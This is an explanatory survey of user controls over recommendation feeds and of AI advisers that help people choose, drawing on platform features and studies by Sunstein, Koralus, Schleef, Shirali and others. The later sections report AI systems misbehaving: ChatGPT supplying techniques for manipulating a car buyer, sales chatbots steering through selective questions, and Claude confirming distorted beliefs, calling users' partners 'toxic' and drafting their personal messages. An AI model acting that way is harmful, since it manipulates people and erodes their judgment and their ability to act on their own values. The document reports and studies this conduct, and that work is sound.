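A survey gives users only an indirect say in their recommendations, because the company writes the question and decides how much the answers count. A control lets a user ask for a change to her own feed. Some controls affect a single post, while others replace the company's ranking. They also differ in what happens if what she watches later contradicts what she asked for.

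### Buttons and resets

Someone who opens a video app for recipes but keeps getting car crashes could start by using a button to reject those videos. Facebook and Instagram let users mark a recommended post "not interested". Facebook users can also tap an X to hide a post, which trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it, according to Meta's *User Control* (updated March 2026).

Pressing "not interested" on a crash video doesn't record the user's reason. She may dislike crashes, or only that channel, or the music. The system has to infer which other videos count as similar, and it combines the press with much other evidence. When Meta (2022) described Facebook's "show more" and "show less" buttons, it said its algorithms already used thousands of signals. Likes and other interactions supplied billions of examples, and the buttons supplied fewer. If the user presses "not interested"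 once and then watches three more crash videos to the end, the viewing may well outweigh the press. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite research suggesting that negative feedback on YouTube has little effect. They add that some people rewatch videos on purpose to get more like them.

A few of Meta's controls work as fixed rules instead. A user can snooze suggested posts for 30 days, or list words and emojis that she doesn't want to see. These rules apply no matter what she watches, but they are crude. A list of words about cars would miss a crash video captioned "wait for it". A vegetarian who hides posts containing "meat" (Meta's example) might also lose a recipe for meat-free lasagne.

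A reset is more drastic. Instagram lets users clear their recommendations, after which the system personalises the feed again from whatever they do next. The woman would lose the recipes along with the crashes. If she still found crashes hard to look away from, the feed could fill with them again within a few evenings, because clearing the record of her impulses doesn't change the impulses themselves.

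In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes a case that calls for a more precise control. Someone spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that a person who removes an inferred interest may expect it to stay removed. The system can keep learning new interests as long as it doesn't infer the rejected one again.

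### Lists of topics

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" comes closer to this. It shows a user the topics it has inferred she is interested in, and she can remove topics or add new ones. Meta launched it for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. She can also use a separate field to list things she wants to see less of, though Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that she can't ask for fewer advertisements.

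Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained how language models made these controls possible in a statement that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems place each post on a kind of map, with similar posts close together. Until recently, a position on the map was only a string of numbers that users couldn't understand. A language model can name a cluster of posts, for example "men's fashion", and people can then accept or reject the name. Mosseri also conceded that as the industry filled the main feed with recommendations, choosing which accounts to follow "quietly stopped working" as a way for people to shape what they saw.

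Adding a topic doesn't permanently raise its ranking. Facebook's version of this feature gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Suppose a man who wants to get into opera adds it to his list. The system scores a typical comedy clip at 6 for him and an opera clip at 4. If the extra weight doubles the opera score to 8, opera ranks first until the boost ends. If he grows to enjoy opera in that time, its ordinary score might rise to 7, and it would stay ahead without the boost. If he skips most of the arias, as beginners often do, its ordinary score might fall to 3, and opera would drop below comedy when the boost ended. Because his response during the boost determines whether opera stays ahead, a temporary boost works for tastes that people acquire quickly, but not for those that take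 a year of effort.

TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters, and says that the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely. Trattner thinks a service should state such limits wherever users choose a setting, because showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A "show less" setting can reasonably adapt to what the user does later, but a pause should last as long as the service said it would, even if the user reads one related article before it ends.

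Outsiders could check whether services honor these controls. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because news coverage of a topic changes over time. Suppose disaster videos fall from 20% to 12% of a user's feed after the user asks for fewer, but also fall from 20% to 15% for similar users who didn't ask. The setting then accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points.

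### Instructions in ordinary language

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting people describe what they want in their own words. A user can type a request into a chatbot prompt, which affects both the main feed and Reels. If she marks a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may also ask what she liked or disliked about it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). This addresses the main weakness of using the button alone, because she can now explain that she dislikes the crashes and not the channel. Meta says the recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

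Users can also make distinctions in a written request that they can't make by choosing from a list of topics. Trattner's example is "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which separates a source from a subject it covers.

Facebook combines a user's request with its existing signals, so the request may not be enough to keep a topic out of her feed. Suppose a user has watched so many crash videos that a new one scores 12, while a recipe scores 6. She writes "no more car crashes", and the system takes 5 points off every crash video. The crash video still ranks higher, by 7 to 6. A filter would have removed it whatever its score. Every crash video she then watches to the end raises the score further, so a request that works at first might later stop working.

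Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a feature called "Dear Algo" that lets users adjust their feeds by writing a public post addressed to the algorithm. Each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples include asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or for fewer about a television show that the user hasn't watched yet. The three-day limit suits temporary requests like these, but someone who wanted a permanently calmer feed would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year. Because requests are public, a person who is trying to stop drinking may also be reluctant to ask for fewer posts about bars.

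### Changing the data or the whole ranking

A user could also keep the company's ranking and change the data behind it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, built an interactive mock-up of this, styled after TikTok, and walked 19 people through it. One page had sliders for five types of data:

- demographics, such as age and location
- past searches
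- behaviour such as clicks and viewing time
- topics and creators the user had chosen to follow
- the activity of friends and similar users

A coloured icon on each video showed which type of data had counted most towards recommending it, and roughly how much. Another setting let people choose whether recent or long-term behaviour should matter more. A "data diary" recorded how searches, follows and skips had changed the recommendations over time.

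Participants said the features helped them understand how their actions affected what they saw and eased worries about unwanted inferences and narrow feeds. Farah, the woman who took posts aimed at conservative Muslims as a sign of who she was, could get much of what she needed from the icon. It could show her that the posts came from her location, not anything she had done, and she could then turn down the demographics slider. The mock-up is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that the sliders work, because Wu and colleagues built it to provoke discussion and people who praise a slider in an interview may never use it.

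The most powerful control lets users choose how their feed is ranked. Meta's users can switch to a feed that shows the newest posts first from accounts they follow, or to one limited to friends or favourite accounts, and on Threads they can build feeds around particular topics or people. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* directs people who want short videos that Facebook hasn't personalised to the search feature in the Feeds tab, which is little help if they have nothing particular in mind. Bluesky, a smaller network, goes furthest by letting outside developers and ordinary users publish feeds, each with its own ranking rule. Anyone can subscribe to several and switch between them.

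Some of these rankings remove the conflict between instruction and behaviour. A newest-first feed puts posts in the same order however long the woman stares at a crash. But she also loses personalisation, which may be how she found her favourite recipes. Building a feed from scratch also takes work, and Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. Subscribing to somebody else's feed is much easier, but the subscriber has to judge whether it is any good.

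### Can people tell which ranking serves them?

In 1997 Resnick and Varian imagined online shops and recommenders as separate businesses, so that a customer could take her preferred recommender to any shop. Francis Fukuyama and co-authors revived the idea of separating recommenders from the services that use them in 2020, under the name "middleware". Middleware protects people only if they can recognise a ranking that works for them. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether they can.

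Schleef recruited people online and analysed the choices of 284 of them. Participants first revealed their attitude to risk by saying how much certain money they would accept instead of a 50% chance of $10. In each later round they picked a lottery from a ranked list of ten, and every lottery had stated chances of paying $10, $5 or nothing. For ten rounds, an algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to that participant. For another ten, a "platform" algorithm also counted what each lottery would cost the platform:

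Platform score = value to the participant − expected payout

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The platform algorithm therefore favours lotteries that the person likes but that are cheap to provide, much as a music service might favour songs with low royalties. By Schleef's formulas, a cautious person who would swap a 50% chance of $10 for a certain $2.50 produces these scores:

| Lottery | Value to the person | Expected payout | Platform score |
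|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | 0.71 | $5.00 | 0.21 |
| $10 or $5, with equal chances | 0.85 | $7.50 | 0.10 |
| $10 or nothing, with equal chances | 0.50 | $5.00 | 0.00 |

The lottery that pays $10 or $5 can never pay less than the certain $5, and it ranks first when only the person's interests count. The platform algorithm ranks the certain $5 above it.

Participants chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them per round with the platform algorithm than with the other algorithm. They seem to have trusted the worse ranking less, since they chose the top item 21% of the time under the platform algorithm and 45% under the other.

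Schleef then gave everyone a dollar and a slider that set the odds of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. Even odds were free, and each percentage point away from them cost two cents. On average, participants spent $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm, which moved the odds from 50% to 57%. The amount they paid was largely unrelated to how much they stood to gain. The most risk-seeking group paid the most, nearly $0.40, though this average is uncertain because the group was small. People close to neutral about risk paid less, although they had more to lose from the platform algorithm.

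Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The experiment supports that caution, though its design made choosing well harder in some ways and easier in another. Participants saw only the labels "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", with no explanation of what either was for. The better algorithm also wasn't worth its price to anyone in money terms, so a shrewd participant might have paid nothing. But participants could see every lottery's odds, while a person comparing two video feeds has no such figures, and the difference may show only after weeks. A service could make the comparison easier by publishing, for each ranking it offers, the share of users who call their time on it well spent.

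### Training a feed by refusing it

People who never open a settings page can still influence their feed through what they agree to watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this succeeds. In its model, which builds on the two-minds model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's reflective side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive side decides how long they stay.

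In one of Shirali's examples, a woman turns on a music service at work because she wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer, X, whose songs are engaging but distract her. Suppose that once she accepts a song by X she stays for 12 songs on average, while calm music holds her for four. The service wants as much listening as possible. If she always accepts calm music and accepts X with probability f, the service expects four songs from suggesting calm music and 12f from suggesting X. Calm music is the better choice for the service only if 12f is less than 4, so she has to refuse X more than two times in three. In Shirali's notation, the condition is

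f(a) < α(a) / α(b)

Here a is the tempting item, b is the one she values more, and 1/α is the average length of a stay. The more tempting X is, the more often she has to say no.

Each time she refuses X, she gives up some enjoyment, because she likes it a little even at work. Whether refusing leaves her better off depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest horizon over which steering the algorithm leaves the user better off than not steering it. In a much simpler calculation than Shirali's, suppose each suggestion of calm music is worth 3 to her, each suggestion of X is worth 1 and each refusal is worth 0, and the service switches to calm music after ten refusals. Alternatively, she could accept X but press a slightly annoying button each time, which reduces the value to her by 0.2, and the service would switch after ten presses.

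| Suggestions she looks ahead | Accepts X every time | Refuses X until the service switches | Presses the button until the service switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 68 |

Refusing X benefits the user only if she looks more than 15 suggestions ahead, while pressing the button benefits her if she looks more than 11 ahead. If the service treated a press as strong evidence and switched after three, she would need to look only four suggestions ahead to benefit from pressing it.

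Shirali proves that every type of user in the model has a critical horizon like this, and that it can be long. Users who look less far ahead than this end up with whatever suits the algorithm. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, shortens the horizon considerably. The listener can use it to show that she objects without giving up the music in the meantime. The effort is part of why the signal works, since somebody who is happy with X has no reason to bother.

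How much a listener has to do to correct her recommendations also depends on other listeners. If most people who use the service at work want X, the service initially assumes that she does too, and she has to do more to show that she doesn't. Shirali cites research by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerated their differences from other groups for this reason.

The model treats a person's aim as fixed only within a session. The same listener may want hours of X when she gets home, so a correction she makes at work shouldn't always apply in the evening. This is a reason to let requests apply to a single session or expire after a few days.

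Changing recommendations probably takes real users more effort than the model predicts. The model assumes that a user's reflective side is fully rational and sticks to its plan of refusals, and that the service responds to users in the way that benefits it most. Someone scrolling in bed at midnight isn't planning 15 suggestions ahead. She also doesn't know how many refusals it takes to change the feed, so she can't tell whether refusing isn't working or she just hasn't done it enough.

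### Compass: a feed that asks

Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, YouTube Shorts, to take over most of this work. A user writes a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "see more" or "avoid". A language model expands the preference into a short list of the kinds of video that match. As she scrolls, Compass compares each upcoming video with the list. When a match is unclear, it asks her whether the video fits and revises the list based on her answers. If she dislikes a clip after watching several about video games, it offers to create an "avoid" preference for video games. It also occasionally shows her a summary of what she has been watching.

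Compass then changes the feed in three ways:

- It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before she sees them.
- If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them as if she had done so herself. YouTube's algorithm learns from this simulated behaviour.
- If YouTube is slow to respond, it inserts matching videos directly.

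In terms of Shirali's model, the software sends the signals that the user would otherwise have had to send at her own expense.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight people used Compass, and the other seven used a version without the prompts or the monitoring. In that version, they had to open a separate page to revise a preference or start a new round of simulated viewing.

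| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that matched a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The seven people with the manual version made only one refinement between them, an average of 0.14 each. They cared what was in their feeds, since they had created about as many preferences as the Compass group, but one forgot that the system existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind". The Compass group made 92 refinements, 73 of them inside the feed.

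The automatic viewing probably did more to improve the feeds than those refinements did. The Compass feeds matched well from the start and stayed that way, whereas refinements would have improved them gradually. Barua and colleagues also attribute the advantage largely to the simulated behaviour. So the experiment supports two separate claims: people will state and adjust their preferences if prompted while they are watching, and software can act on those preferences without their help.

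Compass was built to raise the share of matching videos, partly by inserting such videos itself. A video can also match "scientific fun facts" and still be a waste of time. Compass users did feel significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 15 people. The variety of videos didn't differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the amount of unwanted content, perhaps because both versions filtered it out.

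All the participants came from a university population, used a desktop computer, and received $80. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also noticed that participants mostly wrote preferences about whatever was on the screen, such as the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and seldom about the pace of the feed or their own compulsive use. The woman with the recipes, for example, would have been more likely to ask Compass to avoid car crashes than to ask it to stop her after five videos.

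Barua and colleagues suggest that simulated viewing could also help someone who moves to a new platform carry her preferences over, or help a parent shape a child's feed. But if millions of people ran such software, a platform's records would fill up with simulated views and likes, and the platform uses those records to choose what everyone else sees.

### Whether control puts the work on users

Giving people controls can look like asking them to repair a product that somebody else designed. Barua and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely discover settings pages, and that even initially keen users forget to return to them. Participants in their own comparison group hardly touched the controls, even though they were paid to take part and had an hour-long introductory session, which ordinary users don't get. The people with the most to gain from a different feed, such as those who struggle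 to resist impulses, may also be the least likely to stop scrolling and look for a menu.

Low use may reflect the design of the controls more than a lack of interest among users, however. In the screen-time experiment that Brown cites, most participants set binding limits on their phone use and kept them. The experiment offered them the limits directly, and each limit stayed in force once set. By contrast, Meta's daily time limit is only a reminder, and its requests on Threads lapse after three days. The Compass results suggest that a well-timed question can greatly increase use, and participants became less likely to reject the prompts as the sessions went on.

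Prompts have a drawback too, because whoever writes them chooses what the user thinks about. A company could ask "More like this?" after every video a viewer finishes, and so collect her approval for what it was going to show her anyway. If it instead asked "You planned to watch five videos and you're on your ninth. Shall we stop here?", it would take her reflective side more seriously but lose some viewing.

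Good defaults help people who wouldn't respond to any prompt. If 5% of users take up a control that makes their visits 20% more valuable, the average gain across all users is 1%. A better default that improved everyone's visits by 2% would do twice as much good. Trattner likewise says that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

Controls can still contribute to those defaults. Meta used presses of "show more" and "show less" to train a model that predicts people's preferences, just as companies use a few survey answers to predict the ones they didn't collect. Even rare presses can therefore improve feeds for people who never use the buttons, though people who use them may want different things from those who don't.

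No default can account for wishes that a person's history doesn't reveal. Two hip-hop fans with identical listening histories may differ over whether they want to learn to love jazz, and the service can find out only by asking. For common complaints, such as misleading headlines, fixing the ranking for everybody makes more sense than giving each user a button. The objection that controls take work is therefore strongest against those that people have to find and maintain themselves. Prompts plausibly reduce this work, but the direct evidence comes from eight people over ten days.

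Companies could supply much better evidence, because they know how many people use each control and how long the changes last, but they may not like what they find. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* calls the feature a risk for Meta, because AI recommendations drive engagement growth across its apps and widespread use of the controls could reduce the time people spend there. Mosseri maintains that giving people more say is good for Instagram's business.

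## AI advisers that help people choose

Someone who needs a car can tell an AI adviser how far she drives and what she can afford, and get a shortlist in seconds. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. The adviser's reasons can help the buyer think, but they can also persuade her to choose a car that a seller has paid to promote.

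### Costs people impose on themselves

In *Brave New World?*, Cass Sunstein (2024) begins his case for choice engines with a weakness in the labels and warnings that governments use to help consumers. He cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same drawback, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some would pay to stop receiving them. A measure that treats everyone alike can therefore work on average and still upset many people it doesn't help.

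A choice engine, as Sunstein defines it, lets people say something about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. It doesn't have to use AI. For example, a shop's website is a choice engine if it asks for a maximum price, a maximum weight and a minimum battery life, then suggests three laptops. Sunstein is interested in AI because it can tailor advice to each person, which a label can't do.

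The aim is to reduce "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves. People do this because they lack information or have behavioural biases. Sunstein focuses on present bias, which means giving future costs and benefits less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. The idea of internalities assumes that a person remains the same self over time. Sunstein acknowledges that if next year's self were a different person, neglecting its interests would not clearly be irrational.

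### A cheaper car that costs more

Sunstein's example is a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. Present bias might not change the buyer's choice. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for each dollar of future fuel savings, discounted at 4% a year. If the $8,000 is spread evenly over the ten years, it is worth about $6,490 today. A buyer who counted only 16 cents on the dollar would still value it at about $1,040 and choose the efficient car.

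The bias does its damage in closer cases. Suppose the efficient car costs $2,000 more and saves a commuter $600 a year for ten years:

Value of the savings today = 600 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 ≈ $4,870

Buying the efficient car would leave her about $2,870 better off. But if she counts each dollar of savings as 39 cents, the savings seem to be worth only $1,900, so she buys the cheaper car. The $2,870 she gives up is an internality.

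Someone who drives a third as much would be right to buy the cheaper car. So would someone who commutes the same distance but tows a boat and would pay $3,500 for the cheaper car's extra pulling power.

| Driver | Fuel savings, valued today | Value of the cheaper car's pulling power | Result of buying the efficient car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | $4,870 | $0 | Gains $2,870 |
| Occasional driver | $1,620 | $0 | Loses $380 |
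| Commuter with a boat | $4,870 | $3,500 | Loses $630 |

A ban on the cheaper car would help the commuter and harm the other two. A choice engine could advise all three correctly if it asked about mileage and towing. It couldn't do so from sales records, because the commuter and the boat owner buy the same car and only one of them is making a mistake. In an earlier paper on energy policy, Allcott and Sunstein propose rules for deciding when people's choices are reliable evidence of what they prefer.

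Economists disagree about how many buyers resemble the commuter. Sunstein reports that buyers respond strongly to changes in petrol prices, and that they didn't choose different cars when researchers told them about fuel costs. Both findings suggest that buyers already took fuel costs into account. But a study of hybrids found that many people bought standard cars even though a hybrid would have saved them money and the standard car had no obvious advantage. If most buyers already consider fuel costs, a choice engine would save them time more than money. The information experiment could also mean that present-biased buyers ignore good advice, which would be less welcome to Sunstein.

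A choice engine could also count harm to other people in its ranking. Sunstein suggests showing the ranking with and without that harm, using a figure such as $100 for each ton of carbon dioxide. If burning $600 less fuel avoids two tons, the occasional driver would avoid two-thirds of a ton a year, worth about $540 over ten years. The efficient car would then come out $160 ahead. She herself would still be $380 worse off, so she should know whether the ranking she sees includes harm to others.

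### How hard to push

Choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees, and Sunstein uses retirement plans as an example. An employer who offers a menu of suitable plans isn't paternalistic. A mildly paternalistic employer might recommend one plan, or enrol people in it and let them leave easily. A moderately paternalistic system puts obstacles in front of plans with high fees, such as extra information, several clicks, or the question "are you sure you want to?" Sunstein calls these "light patterns", as opposed to the dark patterns that companies use against their customers. A highly paternalistic system forbids every plan except the one it judges best, or makes the others extremely hard to get.

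For the car buyers, a moderate version might ask anyone choosing the cheaper car to confirm that they expect to spend $600 more a year on fuel. Confirming would take the boat owner a few seconds, whereas a ban would cost him $630. When a system can't identify with certainty who is making a mistake, there is good reason to ask for confirmation rather than impose a ban. Sunstein also wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things.

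Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends choice engines as part of the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should usually choose for themselves, because they know far more about their own situation than outsiders do. Sunstein (2020), in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, had already traced this argument to both thinkers.
2. People still lack information and have biases, so they sometimes harm their future selves.
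3. A single rule for everyone ignores the differences between people.
4. AI can learn enough about each person to correct particular mistakes, and it can leave every option open.
5. AI can therefore improve people's lives without taking away the freedom that Mill and Hayek defended.

The fourth step depends on who builds the system. Sunstein warns that choice engines may have too little information about their users, may be biased, and may serve people who want to exploit customers. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, including showing a luxury model first, so that the target car seems reasonably priced, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total. He proposes legal safeguards, including limits on hidden fees and on "dominated" options, which are worse than another option in some respect and better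 in none.

### An adviser that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus agrees that people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but thinks personalised nudging is the wrong way to help. He warns that nudging by AI could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism" if it spread across most of life.

Part of the objection is about accountability. When everyone sees the same warning on a can of soda, people can argue about it in public. If an AI system shows each person something different, people have no common experience to discuss and may not realise there is a policy. Koralus also worries that people will stop learning. Employers often enrol staff by default in pension plans that hold index funds, which may be sensible today. But people who have never had to think about their pensions will be less prepared if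 economic conditions change and the default stops being a good one.

Koralus adds that nobody would hire an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, so such nudges make sense only if someone else controls the system. This argument is less convincing, because people can want a tool that restrains them, as the phone users in the screen-time experiment did, as long as they set it themselves.

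Koralus instead proposes an adviser modelled on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions and reached a view that survives them. The tutor doesn't try to convert students to a particular view, and they may never learn what the tutor thinks. Koralus calls the state the tutor aims for "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of the questions that properly bear on it.

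One of Koralus's examples shows how this differs from a nudge. Someone in a hurry opens a food delivery app and is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. They would make the same choice after an hour's thought. Then a banner appears with the text "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?", and they order something else for fear of missing out. The banner led to a choice the person wouldn't defend on reflection, even though it removed no options and contained nothing false. Because the banner was phrased as a question, the example also shows that asking questions isn't enough to make an adviser Socratic.

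The adviser Koralus proposes can't raise every possible question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, has no duty to consider whether a better dinner is going on elsewhere. Koralus wants the adviser to draw its questions from communities the user trusts, such as experienced drivers or personal finance groups, and wants users to own the list of questions and be able to change it. Koralus also calls for strict privacy and a market in competing advisers. This is still a proposal, with no working system or trial.

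A seller can also influence buyers by choosing which questions to ask. For example, a dealer's chatbot might ask the commuter about acceleration, legroom and colour, but never about mileage. Her own answers would then lead her to the cheaper car. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test of this problem with only simulated shoppers. Koralus anticipates the problem and says that the adviser must itself be seeking the truth. The buyer has no obvious way to check that, because she would have to notice a question the adviser never asked.

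### An adviser that finds new options

Michael Schrage, whose hopes for recommenders as self-help appeared at the start, has developed a different design with David Kiron, which they call an "intelligent choice architecture". MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* describes a system that combines predictive and generative AI to create and refine options as well as rank them. The system also explains the trade-offs between options and learns from the results which ones to offer next time.

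Suggesting new options can help someone whose real problem is a poor set of choices. If the commuter is comparing two new cars, the system might suggest buying a three-year-old hybrid, or riding in a colleague's car four days a week and renting one for holidays. These options might be better than anything on her list, and Sunstein's ranking or a tutor's questions might not have produced them.

Kiron and Schrage write mainly for managers, and a technology company sponsored their report. They base the idea on interviews with senior leaders in six industry groups. The interviews can show what executives hope for or think they have seen, but not whether people make better decisions with such a system. A company also chooses its system's goals, so a bank could use the same design to invent loans that suit the bank.

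### When good advice weakens judgment

Sunstein's critics at the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, think a choice engine is most dangerous when it works. Their essay on "Liberal AI", *Brave New Nudge*, argues that Sunstein uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill said that people know their own circumstances best, but he also held that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only through use. Sunstein has noticed this side of Mill, remarking that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic".

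On this view, someone who accepts a choice engine's recommendation may get a better car but loses practice at weighing trade-offs. One purchase makes no difference, but after ten years of accepting good advice on every important decision, she may no longer be able to tell when she should refuse it, even though she still can. The more the engine outperforms her own judgment, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less she practises. This also makes her easier to exploit if the company that runs the engine later tries to.

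The essay distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, deciding for oneself what to want. Choice engines are supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. But someone has to decide which of a person's leanings are biases. If the system treats the boat owner's love of his boat as a lack of self-control, it has replaced his standard with its own, and he may come to agree with the system.

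As evidence, the essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This supports the claim that help can prevent learning, but the students were trying to learn, which most car buyers aren't. Car buyers also have little skill for an adviser to erode, because they may buy a car only once in several years and never find out what the other car would have been like. Mill's argument is stronger for choices that people make often and can learn from, such as what to eat, what to watch or how to reply to a friend.

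Sunstein's earlier work contains some possible replies. *Hayekian behavioral economics*, the published version of the 2020 draft, addresses who defines the ideal chooser. It recommends looking at what real people choose when they are consistent, informed, actively choosing, free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and paying attention to all the relevant features. A choice engine could base its standard on this evidence instead of its designers' opinions. That would help with the commuter, because data on well-informed commuters would show how much they value fuel savings. It would help less with the boat owner, whose tastes are unusual.

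Here too, Pettigrew's case of the reluctant father counts against another possible reply, the "as judged by themselves" test for nudges, which Sunstein restates in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*.

The most persuasive reply is that people have always given up skills they no longer needed. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which it doesn't count as disempowering. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people needed that skill to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values. By this standard, the commuter can safely leave the discounting of fuel costs to software, but the boat owner should still decide for himself what his boat is worth to him.

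### Learning one's own taste

Omid Rafieian and Si Zuo, who study marketing at Cornell, measured a version of this trade-off with film recommendations. Their paper, *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, compares a simulated viewer who always follows a recommender with one who chooses alone. Both viewers start out unsure of their own tastes and learn from what they watch.

The comparison uses regret, the gap between the best available item and the one the viewer picks with the recommender's help. If she would give the best available film five stars but picks one she gives four, her regret is one star. Rafieian and Zuo add "counterfactual regret", the regret she could expect if the recommender disappeared and she had to choose for herself.

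The comparison used ratings from a small group of people who had rated many films on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers held back 20 of each person's rated films so that they could score each choice by the person's real rating. Viewers who followed the recommender chose better films. The recommender even outperformed a simulated viewer who knew her own tastes perfectly, because it could use other people's experience of features that nobody can judge before watching. But viewers who followed it learned less about their own preferences and made worse choices without it than viewers who had explored alone.

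When the recommender was unavailable at random for a small share of the time, viewers learned almost as much as those who always chose alone, and lost little enjoyment. Suppose a viewer's regret, the number of stars by which a pick falls short of the best choice, averages 0.4 a night when the recommender picks and 1 when she picks for herself. If the recommender is off one night in ten, her average regret rises only to 0.46.

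The study used real film ratings but simulated viewers' learning with a formula that Rafieian and Zuo chose, so it did not measure whether any real viewer's judgment improved or declined. People might open another app when the recommender is missing. Still, the idea is easy to test, and it suits films better than medical treatment, where a bad choice would do more harm than watching a film rated half a star lower.

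### What people hand over to a chatbot

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for signs of dependence in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower a user:

- It might give her a distorted picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
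- She might hand over her moral judgments, by asking whether she is a good person and accepting the answer.
- She might hand over actions that express her values, such as writing to her partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

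In the worst conversations, Claude made many of the person's choices for them. Some users asked what to say to a romantic interest, received a complete message with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one. In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Users usually asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them. People who were vulnerable or treated Claude as an authority were more likely to have these conversations.

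These figures measure potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the person values or does next. The researchers found clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action that didn't reflect the user's values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. They describe the figures as a broad picture, not precise estimates. Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, which still allows for many errors between "mild" and "moderate".

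The most worrying result for anyone who wants to train an adviser on feedback is that users tended to approve of these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The exceptions were conversations in which users showed that they had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. These users said things like "it wasn't me" and gave ratings well below average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

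Asking people a few days later, as some designers suggest for feeds, would therefore catch only part of the problem. By then, the person who sent the wrong message to her sister will know it was a mistake, but the person who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him will probably still be grateful for the advice.

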